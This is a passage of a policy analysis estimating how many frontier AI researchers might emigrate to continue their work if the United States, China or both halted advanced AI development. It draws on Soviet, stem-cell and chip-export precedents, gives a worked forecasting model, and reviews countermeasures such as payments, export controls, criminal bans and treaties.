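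Before 1992, the mathematicians who went to America had published ten more papers each than those who stayed, and they later published more than the typical American mathematician. In *Who Leaves and Who Stays*, Ganguli found a similar pattern among more than 15,000 Russian scientists in many fields, with the emigrants younger and more productive than those who stayed. By contrast, foreign graduates who leave America in ordinary times are, if anything, slightly weaker than those who stay. A crisis that affects everyone may therefore change who leaves as well as how many, in which case *KD* would understate the know-how a country loses.

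The Soviet emigrants added less to American mathematics than one would expect from their records. American mathematicians in the fields where Soviet mathematicians were strong published less after 1992, and some moved to weaker universities or stopped publishing. The emigrants' papers roughly made up for the loss. Borjas and Doran attribute this to competition for a limited number of jobs and limited space in journals. Foreign AI labs with too few chips could have the same problem if many experts arrived at once.

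Soviet ideas did spread, though. The share of American citations that went to Soviet papers roughly tripled. Even papers from before 1990 received about 40% more attention than expected from the earlier trend. Those papers had been in print all along, but Americans could now ask the people who understood them. They could telephone those who hadn't emigrated, so emigration was only part of the cause.

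Close to 10,000 Russian scientists and engineers moved to the United States during the 1990s, by one estimate in *Does Immigration Help Diffuse Knowledge* (Ganguli, 2014). Arrivals jumped early in the decade and remained high for several years. Leaving Russia required money, a visa and a job offer, and many scientists had none of these at first.

Far more people gave up research than emigrated. According to the Carnegie Endowment, many leading scientists took top posts abroad, while thousands of others left science altogether. Ganguli's *Saving Soviet Science* (2011) cites Russian government estimates that the number of researchers fell between 1991 and 1993 by 31% in industrial science and 35% in higher education, but by only 6.5% in the Academy of Sciences, which did most of the leading basic research. These declines include people who emigrated. Most of those who left had better-paid work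 to go to in the new private sector, as AI engineers would during a halt.

### Whether payments kept scientists at home

In 1993 the financier George Soros gave $500, about a year's salary, to each of more than 26,000 scientists in the former Soviet Union. Scientists qualified if they applied, had published three papers in good journals since 1988, and met a few other conditions. Ganguli used the three-paper cutoff to compare scientists who had just qualified with those who had just missed.

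The grants were effective at keeping people in research. In Ganguli's 2011 draft, about half of those who just missed the cut-off were still publishing between 1998 and 2002, and a grant raised that share by about 40 percentage points. The size of this effect is uncertain because qualifying raised the chance of receiving a grant by only about 15 points. The result applies to people with modest publication records. The published version, Ganguli (2017), also finds that the grants kept scientists in research and more than doubled publications among people near the cut-off.

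The evidence on emigration is weaker. Ganguli found no significant effect nationwide, but the grants seem to have reduced emigration from Moscow, where moves were easier to arrange. A second type of grant, for the research teams of the best scientists, seems to have made emigration more likely, perhaps because it kept team leaders productive enough to attract foreign offers.

Foreign money soon supported much of Russian science. According to one estimate in Dezhina and Graham's 2002 paper, foreign sources paid for about half of Russian basic research in 1995. By 2002, emigration had slowed and the Russian government was spending more again, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement was due to the foreign grants.

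Western governments worried most about weapons researchers. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which in 1994 began paying former weapons scientists to do civilian research. A similar centre opened in Kyiv. The funders aimed to keep these scientists from selling their skills to countries such as Iran or North Korea, and let them stay in their own institutes with their colleagues.

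The political scientist Deborah Ball and the sociologist Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian scientists in 2002 and 2003. About a fifth would consider working in such a country, and those who had received Western grants were less willing. This suggests the grants helped, but the survey asked only about intentions, and the scientists who won grants may have been less inclined to go in the first place. Few weapons scientists are known to have gone, but such moves would be secret, and nobody knows how many would have left without the payments.

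Soros paid scientists to continue research they had already chosen, whereas a government that halted AI would have to pay people to do something else. Frontier AI researchers can earn millions of dollars a year.

### American staff at Chinese chip companies

On 7 October 2022 the American government restricted exports of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. It also barred "US persons" from supporting advanced chip production there without a licence. The term covers anyone in the United States, as well as American citizens and permanent residents abroad, so an American engineer at an advanced chip plant in Wuhan could break American law by working there without a licence.

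Within days, American equipment makers withdrew staff from Yangtze Memory, China's leading maker of memory chips, and the Dutch company ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. The Financial Times reported that Yangtze Memory had asked Americans in core technical jobs to leave. A social media post falsely claimed that every American in China's chip industry had resigned in a single day.

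The Wall Street Journal found at least 43 American citizens in senior posts at 16 publicly traded Chinese chip companies. One was Gerald Yin, founder of the equipment maker AMEC, who had spent two decades in Silicon Valley. Yin continued to run AMEC, and a later annual report listed Yin as a Chinese citizen. Nobody seems to have published a count of how many people resigned, moved to permitted work, obtained a licence or gave up American citizenship.

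The rule worked in the short run because large companies did not want to risk American penalties, but it did less to restrain people who were willing to change nationality. It would also not cover many of the people who matter in an AI halt, such as a Chinese engineer on an H-1B visa, who counts as a US person while living in San Francisco but not after moving to Beijing.

AI researchers in America would probably comply more often than these people did, because refusing would mean starting a new life abroad. These people already lived in China, and complying meant giving up a job there.

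### Inventors and taxes

Tax changes are much milder than a ban, but they happen often enough for economists to measure the response. *Taxation and the International Mobility of Inventors* (Akcigit, Baslandze and Stantcheva, 2016) used patent records since 1977 to study where inventors in eight rich countries chose to live, concentrating on "superstars", the 1% with the most highly cited patents.

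If a country raises its top tax rate from 40% to 46%, a highly paid inventor keeps 54 cents of each extra dollar instead of 60, or 10% less. By the main estimates, the country would end up with about 10% fewer foreign superstar inventors but only about 0.3% fewer of its own. Inventors in multinational companies responded more strongly, perhaps because their employer could transfer them. Taxes mattered less to inventors in a country where their company did more of its research.

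These percentages are a good reason to estimate departures separately for foreign and domestic researchers. Foreigners were a small minority of inventors in most of these countries, so even a strong response involved few people, but about two thirds of leading researchers in American AI took their first degree abroad. The percentages cannot simply be scaled up to predict the effect of a halt, because a halt would take away the work and not just some of the pay. They also combine foreigners who left with those who decided not to come.

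### The cases compared

The table gives the nearest available figures. Several of them describe papers or jobs, because nobody followed the individual researchers.

| Case | Share who left the country | Share who changed topic or stopped | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stem cell scientists, United States, from 2001 | No clear rise in departures | Unknown, but output fell to less than half the expected level | Lowest in 2002 and 2003, recovered by 2007 |
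| Stem cell scientists in ten restrictive countries | Unknown | Output 56% to 61% below expected, including any work lost to emigration | Not measured |
| Soviet mathematicians, from 1991 | 9%, or perhaps 17% of those still working | Unknown | Several years |
| Russian researchers in general, 1991 to 1993 | Unknown, but probably a small part of the total fall | 6.5% to 35% fewer researchers, including emigrants | Two years |
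| American staff at Chinese chip companies, from October 2022 | Unknown | Unknown | First withdrawals within days |
| Superstar inventors, for a 10% cut in what they keep of extra pay | About 10% fewer foreigners and 0.3% fewer natives, including people who never came | Not measured | Not measured |

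## Forecasting departures under a halt: a worked example

Suppose the United States halted advanced AI development and no other country joined. To forecast how many researchers would continue frontier work abroad within a year, an analyst can multiply four numbers:

leavers = *N* × *w* × *e* × *c*

*N* is the number of people in the country with frontier skills, and *w* is the share of them who want to continue the banned work enough to emigrate for it. A share *e* of those willing to emigrate can enter a country that allows the work, and a share *c* of those who can enter find an employer with enough computing power. *D*, the share of the original group who continue the work elsewhere, is *w* × *e* × *c*.

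If 1,000 people had frontier skills, 200 of them wanted to go, 140 of those could enter a suitable country and 70 of those found a suitable job, *D* would be 7%.

### Choosing the inputs

In late 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that the top AI companies had about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds were critical to frontier development. The companies have grown quickly since. Anthropic went from roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 in September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Many of these employees sell or support products, but if half do technical work, Anthropic alone has more than 2,600 technical staff. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) gives a plausible range of thousands to tens of thousands of researchers relevant to frontier development.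 At the low end, a technologist quoted in Brookings' *Researchers united* guessed that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, though that number has grown. The example uses totals of 3,000, 5,000 and 10,000.

Nobody has measured *w*, so the analyst has to estimate it from departures in other circumstances. About 2.3% of Chinese-origin AI researchers in America leave in an ordinary year. This is a reasonable floor for departures under a ban, since a ban would give people a new reason to go. It is a less reliable floor for *D*, because many of those who left became professors and probably did no frontier work.

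The high case is based on Soviet mathematicians, of whom perhaps 17% of those still working emigrated over several years after 1991. The example assumes the same share of AI researchers would leave within one year, because they have more savings and better job offers than the mathematicians had. The middle case of 7% is a judgement. It is three times the ordinary rate, but well below the Soviet figure because few American stem cell scientists seem to have emigrated when their government restricted funding.

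The share who could enter another country is probably high. About a third of leading researchers in America took their first degree in China, and those who are still Chinese citizens need no visa to work there. Many of the others could get a visa for Britain, Canada or Singapore.

Computing power is a tighter limit. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes many Chinese labs as "compute-poor" and reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in one year as China's MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. But DeepSeek came close to OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training computation, so it is hard to know how much computing power a lab needs.

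| Input | Low | Middle | High | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with frontier skills (*N*) | 3,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | Inferred from estimates of lab staff |
| Would emigrate to continue (*w*) | 10% | 20% | 35% | Assumed |
| Can enter a suitable country (*e*) | 60% | 70% | 80% | Inferred from nationalities and visa rules |
| Find an employer with enough computing power (*c*) | 40% | 50% | 60% | Assumed |
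| Share who continue abroad (*D*) | 2.4% | 7% | 17% | Calculated |
| Number who continue abroad | 72 | 350 | 1,680 | Calculated |

None of the four inputs was measured. The measured 2.3% is a guide only to the product of the three shares in the low case, not to each share. For example, if 5% wanted to go, 80% of those could enter a suitable country and 60% of those found a job, *D* would still be 2.4%.

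### Which input matters most

Willingness to emigrate (*w*) affects *D* the most. With the other inputs at their middle values, raising *w* from 10% to 35% raises *D* from 3.5% to about 12%. Varying *c* across its range changes *D* only from 5.6% to 8.4%, and varying *e* changes it only from 6% to 8%. *N* has no direct effect on *D*, but varying it changes the number of leavers from 210 to 700, about as much as varying willingness does.

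This ranking depends on how wide the ranges are. If foreign labs had room for only 5% of the people who could reach them, *D* would be 0.7% in the middle case, and willingness would hardly matter.

The inputs also affect one another. In the high case, 1,680 people would need frontier jobs abroad. The ten foreign labs in the earlier invented example had room for only about 710 newcomers, which would limit *D* to about 7%. An analyst who raises *w* should therefore usually lower *c*.

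To turn *D* into lost know-how, suppose that 20% of frontier know-how exists only in the United States, so the rest of the world starts with 80%. If those who leave know as much on average as those who stay, the rest of the world ends up with 80.5% in the low case, 81.4% in the middle case and 83.4% in the high case.

### What lab staff think about slowing down

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. A copy of that day's signatory list, posted by akrolsmir (2026), has 1,134 entries, some of them anonymous. They include 533 people at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta.

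The 533 Anthropic employees who signed were at least 10% of its staff, judging by its September headcount. That is a lot for a public letter. They include people whose departure would matter a great deal, such as Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining, but also recruiters and sales staff. The employees who did not sign may have disagreed with the letter, stayed out of politics or never seen it.

The letter's signatories are not yet asking anyone to slow down. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, says "they don't want a pause" but do want the option of one later, with a third party to support it. The letter, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, notes that both companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

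Several signatories made their support conditional. Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic wrote, "We can't do this unless everyone does." Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advanced. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, was afraid of every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. These three signatories might react quite differently to an American halt that China had not joined.

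Concern seems to have grown since July. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved AI alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). In November, more than two dozen sources described the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI for Mills' *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026). Many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted companies to stop training new models entirely.

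These sources are not a random sample, and alarmed people have more reason to talk to a journalist. Someone can oppose releasing a model but still want to build the next one. Mills describes a debate about keeping the strongest models for internal use at the companies, which would let frontier research continue.

Even a reliable poll showing wide support for a slowdown would not settle how many people would leave after a ban, because *D* depends on the minority who most want to continue. If 80% of 5,000 researchers accepted the halt and stayed, the other 1,000 could still fill all 710 foreign places in the earlier example. Current polls also cover people who still have their jobs. After a ban, some might lose their income or the value of their shares, and foreign labs would be making them offers.

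Concern about safety could also lead some researchers to give up frontier work and others to join a foreign lab that was still building powerful models and needed people to make them safe. Those who joined would count toward *D* if their job included helping to train the models.

A ban could also change what people think is acceptable. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* predicts that criminalizing the research would substantially reduce people's willingness to do it. That seems likely for people who stay in the halting country, but it is less clear for those who move somewhere the work is legal.

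On balance, the letter and the reports from inside the labs are a reason to doubt the high value of 35% for *w*, though they do not rule it out. The reason is stronger if the people who would go to China also worry about China winning the race.

### When one departure is enough

Suppose 30 people in the halting country have expertise that foreign labs lack. If each has a 2.3% chance of leaving in a given year, fewer than one will leave on average, but the chance that at least one leaves is about 50%.

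Each person has a 97.7% chance of staying. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all 30 stay is 0.977 multiplied by itself 30 times. For *n* people who each have a chance *p* of leaving,

chance that at least one leaves = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

At 2.3%, this gives 1 − 0.977^30 ≈ 50%. At 7%, it gives 1 − 0.93^30 ≈ 89%.

The chance that a whole team's worth of people leaves is much smaller. The chance that exactly *k* people leave is

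C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from *n*. At 7%, the chances of losing zero, one, two, three or four people add up to about 94.5%, so the chance of losing five or more is only about 6%.

| Each person's chance of leaving in a year | At least one of 30 leaves | Five or more leave |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 50% | under 0.1% |
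| 7% | 89% | 6% |
| 17% | over 99% | 59% |

The first row probably overstates departures by people who would continue frontier work, since the 2.3% includes those who became professors. If each person had a 1% chance of leaving, the chance of losing at least one would be 26%. But a halt could last for years, and at 2.3% a year, the chance of at least one departure within three years is about 88%.

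Whether one person is enough depends on what the foreign lab is missing. A single engineer could tell it which warning sign in a training run matters, but rebuilding a whole training operation takes people from several specialisms.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that important insights rarely stay within one organisation or country, because researchers change jobs often. It cites as evidence the large share of top researchers who earned their first degrees in China. That share shows where researchers studied, but it doesn't measure how much know-how they took with them.

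AI may make a single departure more valuable. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company has a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A researcher who left would benefit from such a system only if the new employer had a similar one and enough chips to run it.

### Colleagues who leave together

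The calculations assume that each person's decision is independent of everyone else's, which is unlikely among colleagues. A founder might recruit an old team, or one engineer's successful move might persuade friends to follow.

Suppose the 30 specialists work in six teams of five, and each team has a 7% chance of leaving together. Every individual still has a 7% chance of going, so *D* is unchanged. But there are now only six independent decisions:

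1 − 0.93^6 ≈ 35%.

If researchers leave only as full teams, the chance that anyone leaves falls from 89% to 35%, but the chance of losing at least five people rises from 6% to 35%. Group departures therefore make the halt safer if foreign labs need only one expert, but much riskier if they need a working team.

Shared circumstances have a similar effect even if colleagues don't consult each other. All 30 people would live under the same law and hear about the same foreign offers. Suppose an analyst thinks the true departure rate for everyone is equally likely to be 2.3% or 17%. The chance of losing five or more people is then about 30%, the average of the two rows in the table. Using the average rate of 9.65% would give only 16%. A forecast based on one average rate can badly understate the risk of a large loss.

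### Where leavers could go

The middle case changes a lot if China halts instead of the United States, or if both do. In the table below, *w* stays at 20% to show the effect of the destinations alone. For all three halts, *e* also covers permission to leave. All the percentages are assumptions.

| | United States only | China only | Both countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main destinations | China, Britain, Canada, France | United States, Britain | Britain, Canada, France, South Korea, Singapore, the Emirates |
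| Would emigrate to continue (*w*) | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Can leave and enter a suitable country (*e*) | 70% | 20% | 50% |
| Find an employer with enough computing power (*c*) | 50% | 80% | 10% |
| *D* | 7% | 3.2% | 1% |

The 50% for *c* under an American halt is an average. Researchers who could join Chinese labs would probably have a better chance of finding enough computing power than those who looked for work in London, Paris or Toronto, especially if the American law also covered Google DeepMind's London office.

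After a Chinese halt, researchers who left could choose from better-equipped employers, since the United States has what Sheehan and Zhuang call a major edge over China in access to advanced chips. China's travel controls and American visa rules would make it harder to get there. The 20% for *e* could easily be too high if China tightened its exit controls at the time of the halt.

A joint halt would close both of the largest job markets. Leavers would have to join smaller labs or persuade another government or a rich investor to buy chips for a new lab. Researchers might also be less willing to leave, because a joint halt is closer to the slowdown that many signatories of the July letter said they could support. But a country outside the agreement might see an opportunity and build large data centres for the newcomers, which would raise *c*.

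A smaller *D* does not always mean a smaller loss of know-how. In the earlier invented example, *K* was 20% for an American halt, 5% for a Chinese one and 60% for a joint one. The know-how that leaves with researchers, *KD*, is then

United States only: 20% × 7% = 1.4 points

China only: 5% × 3.2% ≈ 0.2 points

Both countries: 60% × 1% = 0.6 points.

*D* is seven times as large under an American halt as under a joint one, but the loss is little more than twice as large, because each person who escaped a joint halt could take knowledge that no one in the countries outside it had.

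Such a group might still find it hard to work unnoticed. Scher and colleagues think a determined intelligence service would most likely notice a large project with many researchers and AI chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* adds that people who invent better training methods are easier to detect because they need computing power to test those methods. AI systems could weaken both safeguards, because they are easy to copy and much harder to find than human researchers, especially if they are small enough to run on ordinary computers.

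## What a halting government could do about departures

In the middle case of the worked example, 7% of frontier researchers in the United States continue their work abroad within a year of an American halt. A government could lower that share by making researchers less willing to go (*w*), making it harder to reach another country (*e*), or leaving foreign labs with fewer chips for newcomers (*c*). It could also restrict what departing researchers may pass on.

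| Measure | What it changes | Whom it mainly affects | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid work on permitted research | *w* | People who would be content with another interesting job | People set on building frontier models |
| Secure residence | *w* | Foreign staff on temporary visas | Citizens and permanent residents |
| Export controls on know-how | What leavers may share | People with unpublished knowledge | Anyone willing to break the law abroad |
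| Criminal bans that apply abroad | *w* | Citizens who hope to come home | Foreigners who leave for good |
| Travel limits | *e* | Anyone still in the country | People already abroad |
| Agreements with other countries | *e* and *c* | Everyone who would go to those countries | People who go to a country that refuses |

### Paying people to do something else

A government could pay researchers to work on AI that the halt still permits. Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, researchers could build specialised systems and train general models with up to 10^24 operations, though any run above 10^22 would need approval. Many would find this confining. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, about four times the limit.

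Payments would be expensive for each departure they prevented, because nobody can tell in advance who will leave. Suppose the government paid 5,000 researchers $500,000 a year each, or $2.5 billion in total. If 350 of them would otherwise have left and the money persuaded half of those to stay, each prevented departure would cost

$2.5 billion ÷ 175 ≈ $14 million.

A foreign lab, by contrast, needs to pay only the people it wants. The government could save money by concentrating on the few hundred people who know things foreign labs don't, but it would first have to identify them. The Soros grants to Soviet scientists had no clear effect on emigration nationwide, so they don't help much in predicting the result.

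Safety research is an obvious thing to fund, but it can be hard to separate from the banned work. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind who wanted to make AI safer developed a way to train models on human judgements of their behaviour, and that method later helped make ChatGPT useful. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would have inspectors check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods. A safety team might therefore be unable to try a new training idea, which could push some of the most inventive people abroad.

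### Letting foreign staff stay

Dismissed H-1B workers would have little time to find a new sponsor. Congress could let foreign employees of the affected labs stay and change jobs freely during the halt, or give them permanent residence. Either would cost little money and help the people most likely to have to leave. Many Chinese and Indian engineers wait years for a green card, because people born in any one country can normally receive only about 7% of those available each year.

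Secure residence does not make a frontier job abroad less attractive. Permanent residence also leads after some years to citizenship, and citizens can live abroad without losing the right to return. A temporary right to stay that ended when someone took a frontier job abroad would give people more reason to remain. The main obstacle is political, since the government has been proposing to make H-1B visas more expensive.

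### Treating know-how as an export

American export law already covers unpublished technical information. If an engineer in California explains a controlled process to a Chinese colleague on a temporary visa, the law treats the conversation as an export to China. Officials could add frontier training methods to the list of controlled technologies. Someone who moved to Paris would then need a licence to share those methods with a new employer.

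The same rule would affect foreign researchers who stayed. A lab doing permitted work might use many of the controlled methods, so it would need licences to discuss them with some of its foreign staff. It might move those staff to less interesting projects or stop hiring foreign researchers, and either would give them a reason to leave. Like trade-secret law, the rule would be hard to enforce against people who remembered the methods and took no documents with them.

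Export law generally exempts published information, so a researcher could publish a method at home and make it available to every lab in the world. A government could prevent this by banning publication, but in the United States the First Amendment makes that difficult.

In 1979 a federal judge temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after others published similar information. In 1999 an appeals court treated encryption code as speech and found that the export rules on it violated the First Amendment. The court withdrew that ruling so that it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing.

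These cases leave the law on AI research unsettled. A ban on large training runs would be easier to defend than a ban on explaining a training method to a student, because it mainly restricts what people do with machines. The ban on explaining would restrict speech because of its content, which courts usually accept only if the government has a compelling reason and no less restrictive alternative. Scher and colleagues want research restrictions to be as narrow as possible, and American courts would probably require that.

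### Criminal law that follows people abroad

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently ban superintelligent AI. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill would also immediately pause work on systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and clear rules. That threshold is ten times the limit in Scher and colleagues' treaty. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, people who violated or tried to circumvent the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

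The bill's other prohibitions could affect much more than the largest training runs. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical reading of the text, reports that the bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any one of six "precursor" traits, and that people could be punished for recklessness as well as intent. One trait is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors believe today's models can automate such research, so the bill would apparently outlaw some systems already in use.

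This goes further than a halt that leaves existing systems alone, and it could increase departures. A researcher who stayed and switched to permitted work might lose the AI systems that do much of the coding, while a former colleague in London could keep using similar ones. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI. Under a narrower ban, more researchers would have legal work at home, so fewer would have a reason to leave.

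Sanders and Casar's summary applies the ban to any "person or entity" but does not mention work abroad. The exact wording matters because American courts presume that a federal law applies only inside the country unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. The biological weapons law expressly covers offences by Americans anywhere in the world. A similar clause in an AI law would cover an American engineer who joined a lab in Abu Dhabi, but not normally a Chinese engineer who left San Francisco and continued the work in Beijing.

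The United States might be unable to bring back even an American who left. It has no extradition treaty with China, and many of its treaties apply only to acts that both countries treat as serious crimes. This is one reason the British bill to ban superintelligent AI, which Perrigo reported in September, matters to an American halt. If Britain made the same research a crime, an American who continued it in London could face prosecution there or extradition. London would also stop being one of the easiest places for an English-speaking researcher to continue the work.

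A criminal ban would still deter people who could not be extradited, because few want to give up visiting their parents or children in America. But it would also give researchers who regretted leaving good reason not to come back, and a country that later resumed development could not easily recover the people it had lost. An amnesty for those who returned by a certain date might help, although people who expected one would be less afraid to leave.

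Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, writes that the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Several AI company employees support it, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI.

### Stopping people at the border

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty, gives everyone the right to leave any country, including their own. A government may limit this right by law when necessary for certain purposes, such as national security. In 1999 the committee that monitors the treaty said that a government may not stop people from leaving merely because they hold state secrets. An exit ban on everyone who had worked on pretraining looks very similar. The United States ratified the treaty in 1992, but people generally cannot enforce it directly in American courts.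 China has signed the treaty but not ratified it.

A ban on particular people leaving the country might survive in an American court. In 1981 the Supreme Court let the State Department revoke the passport of Philip Agee, a former CIA officer who was exposing American agents abroad. But Agee had already done serious damage, whereas a researcher with a job offer from Toronto may have done nothing wrong. Revoking American passports would also not stop researchers who travel on Chinese or Indian ones.

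American law in some circumstances lets officials stop foreigners from leaving the country, as they did with Qian Xuesen, a leading Chinese-born rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology. Qian applied for American citizenship in 1949. A year later the government withdrew his security clearance over alleged Communist links, and he tried to go back to China. Officials stopped him from leaving for five years, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date. He returned in 1955 and led the development of China's missiles.

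The delay probably made some of Qian's secrets less useful. But China also gained someone who could organise research and train others, and those abilities stayed useful much longer. AI researchers' knowledge may go out of date faster than a rocket scientist's, so holding these researchers for a year could achieve more. Qian's case also shows that treating researchers with suspicion can lead them to leave, even when the aim is to keep them.

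### Driving people out before the halt

A law usually takes months or years to pass, so researchers who fear an exit ban can leave before it takes effect. *D* would exclude anyone who left before the halt began.

Suppose 2.3% of Chinese-origin researchers leave in an ordinary year, and debate about an exit ban doubles that rate for the two years before a halt. About 9% would then have left by the start of the halt, instead of 4.5%. If the ban reduced departures during the halt from 7% to 3%, the country would have lost slightly more researchers overall than it would have without the ban. Nobody knows whether the rate would double, but a fairly small rise in early departures could cancel much of the ban's benefit.

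Chinese-born staff have particular reason to worry. From 2018 to 2022 the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage and related crimes. It prosecuted several academics for failing to disclose links with China, and some of the cases failed. Around the time the programme ended, Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities and found widespread fear, which led some to consider leaving the country.

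A government could reduce this danger by basing restrictions on people's past work, not their birthplace. It could also pass a law giving foreign staff secure residence before it proposed any penalties. Some Chinese researchers would still be anxious, because officials might enforce a neutral rule unevenly.

### Whether the work would move anyway

In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose argues that a pause would push the development of more capable AI underground and to countries with looser rules. ITIF (2026) similarly objects that the Sanders and Casar proposal would give China a strategic advantage without removing the risks. PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause, replies that America's rivals follow its frontier research and would no longer have that lead to follow if the US stopped.

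The evidence on departures gives only limited support to Belrose's objection. In the hypothetical example where 20% of frontier know-how exists only in America, even if departures matched the high forecast, the researchers who left would take 3.4 of those 20 percentage points abroad, unless they included the few people with exactly the know-how a foreign lab lacked.

The objection is stronger for researchers who are already abroad. An American halt would not require DeepSeek's mostly home-grown team to stop, and Chinese labs would keep working even if no researchers left America.

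PauseAI US may still be right that they would progress more slowly. According to research that Scher and colleagues cite, better methods have reduced the computation needed for a given level of ability about threefold each year. If an American halt removed half of this progress on a multiplicative scale, which is a guess, the yearly gain would fall from a factor of 3 to √3, or about 1.7. After three years, methods would be about 5 times as efficient as at the start, instead of 27 times.

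With methods improving threefold each year, a run of 10^24 operations could match one of today's 10^25 runs after about two years, or about four at the slower rate. So the reply supports a delay but does not show that rivals would stop. They might also increase their research if they saw a chance to take the lead.

A single invention could make these averages misleading. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of normal progress. Eight people wrote the paper that introduced it. If a team with an idea that good left during a halt, its departure could matter more than hundreds of others.

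Work could also continue secretly inside the halting country. Scher and colleagues would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (a widely used type of AI chip) to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their normal maximum speed, they perform about 8 × 10^15 operations a second. A secret team using them could perform 10^22 operations in about two weeks, but would need about four years to perform 10^24.

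Such a team could not secretly train a frontier model on those chips, but it could test new methods on small models and pass anything useful to a foreign lab.

### If China halted too

A joint halt would remove the strongest reason to treat Chinese-born researchers in America as a risk. The same work would be banned in China, so a researcher who moved home to Beijing would not add to *D* unless China broke the agreement. The two governments could therefore drop many restrictions on moving between their countries and concentrate on stopping the work elsewhere.

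A joint halt would also last longer before an outsider caught up. Scher and colleagues think that, without global enforcement, it would probably last a couple of years, compared with about six months for an American pause alone. To hold out longer, the two would need other countries with large data centres, or the money to build them, to agree to several things:

- They would ban the same training runs and research. They would also apply the ban to their own citizens wherever they worked, as the Chemical Weapons Convention already requires for chemical weapons.
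- They would not admit or hire people for the banned work, and would prosecute or extradite those who did it.
- They would put large groups of chips in monitored facilities.
- They would let inspectors check compliance, including by interviewing researchers.

These countries would give up a chance to recruit excellent researchers and perhaps take the lead in AI. Scher and colleagues suggest offering them security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and imposing economic sanctions on any that still refused. The Sanders and Casar bill takes a similar approach in less detail. It would make international agreements, allied coordination and export controls American policy, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the new department would have to work with the State Department to pursue agreements.

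Limits on chip exports could give other countries a reason to join the halt. An earlier Sanders bill, from March 2026, would restrict exports of key AI hardware to countries without comparable laws, according to congress.wiki's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*. If such limits halved the share of leavers who could find an employer with enough chips, *D* would fall from 7% to 3.5% in the middle case, without stopping anyone from travelling. The limits would probably be more effective against the Emirates than against China, which can make some of its own chips, and they would do little about chips that foreign labs already had.

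The interviews may be harder to arrange than they look in the treaty. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United Nations gave weapons inspectors the right to question Iraqi scientists in private. By early March, only ten of the 38 people asked had accepted on the inspectors' terms. AI researchers in a free country would have less to fear from their government, but they might still worry about revealing a company's secrets. Researchers in China might worry about what officials would do after the inspectors left.

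Inspectors would also need to know who had the relevant skills, and a list of those people would be very useful to foreign recruiters. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could misuse the tracking of researchers, and suggest narrow legal powers, shared international control and transparency as safeguards. Too much transparency, though, would give the list to countries outside the agreement.
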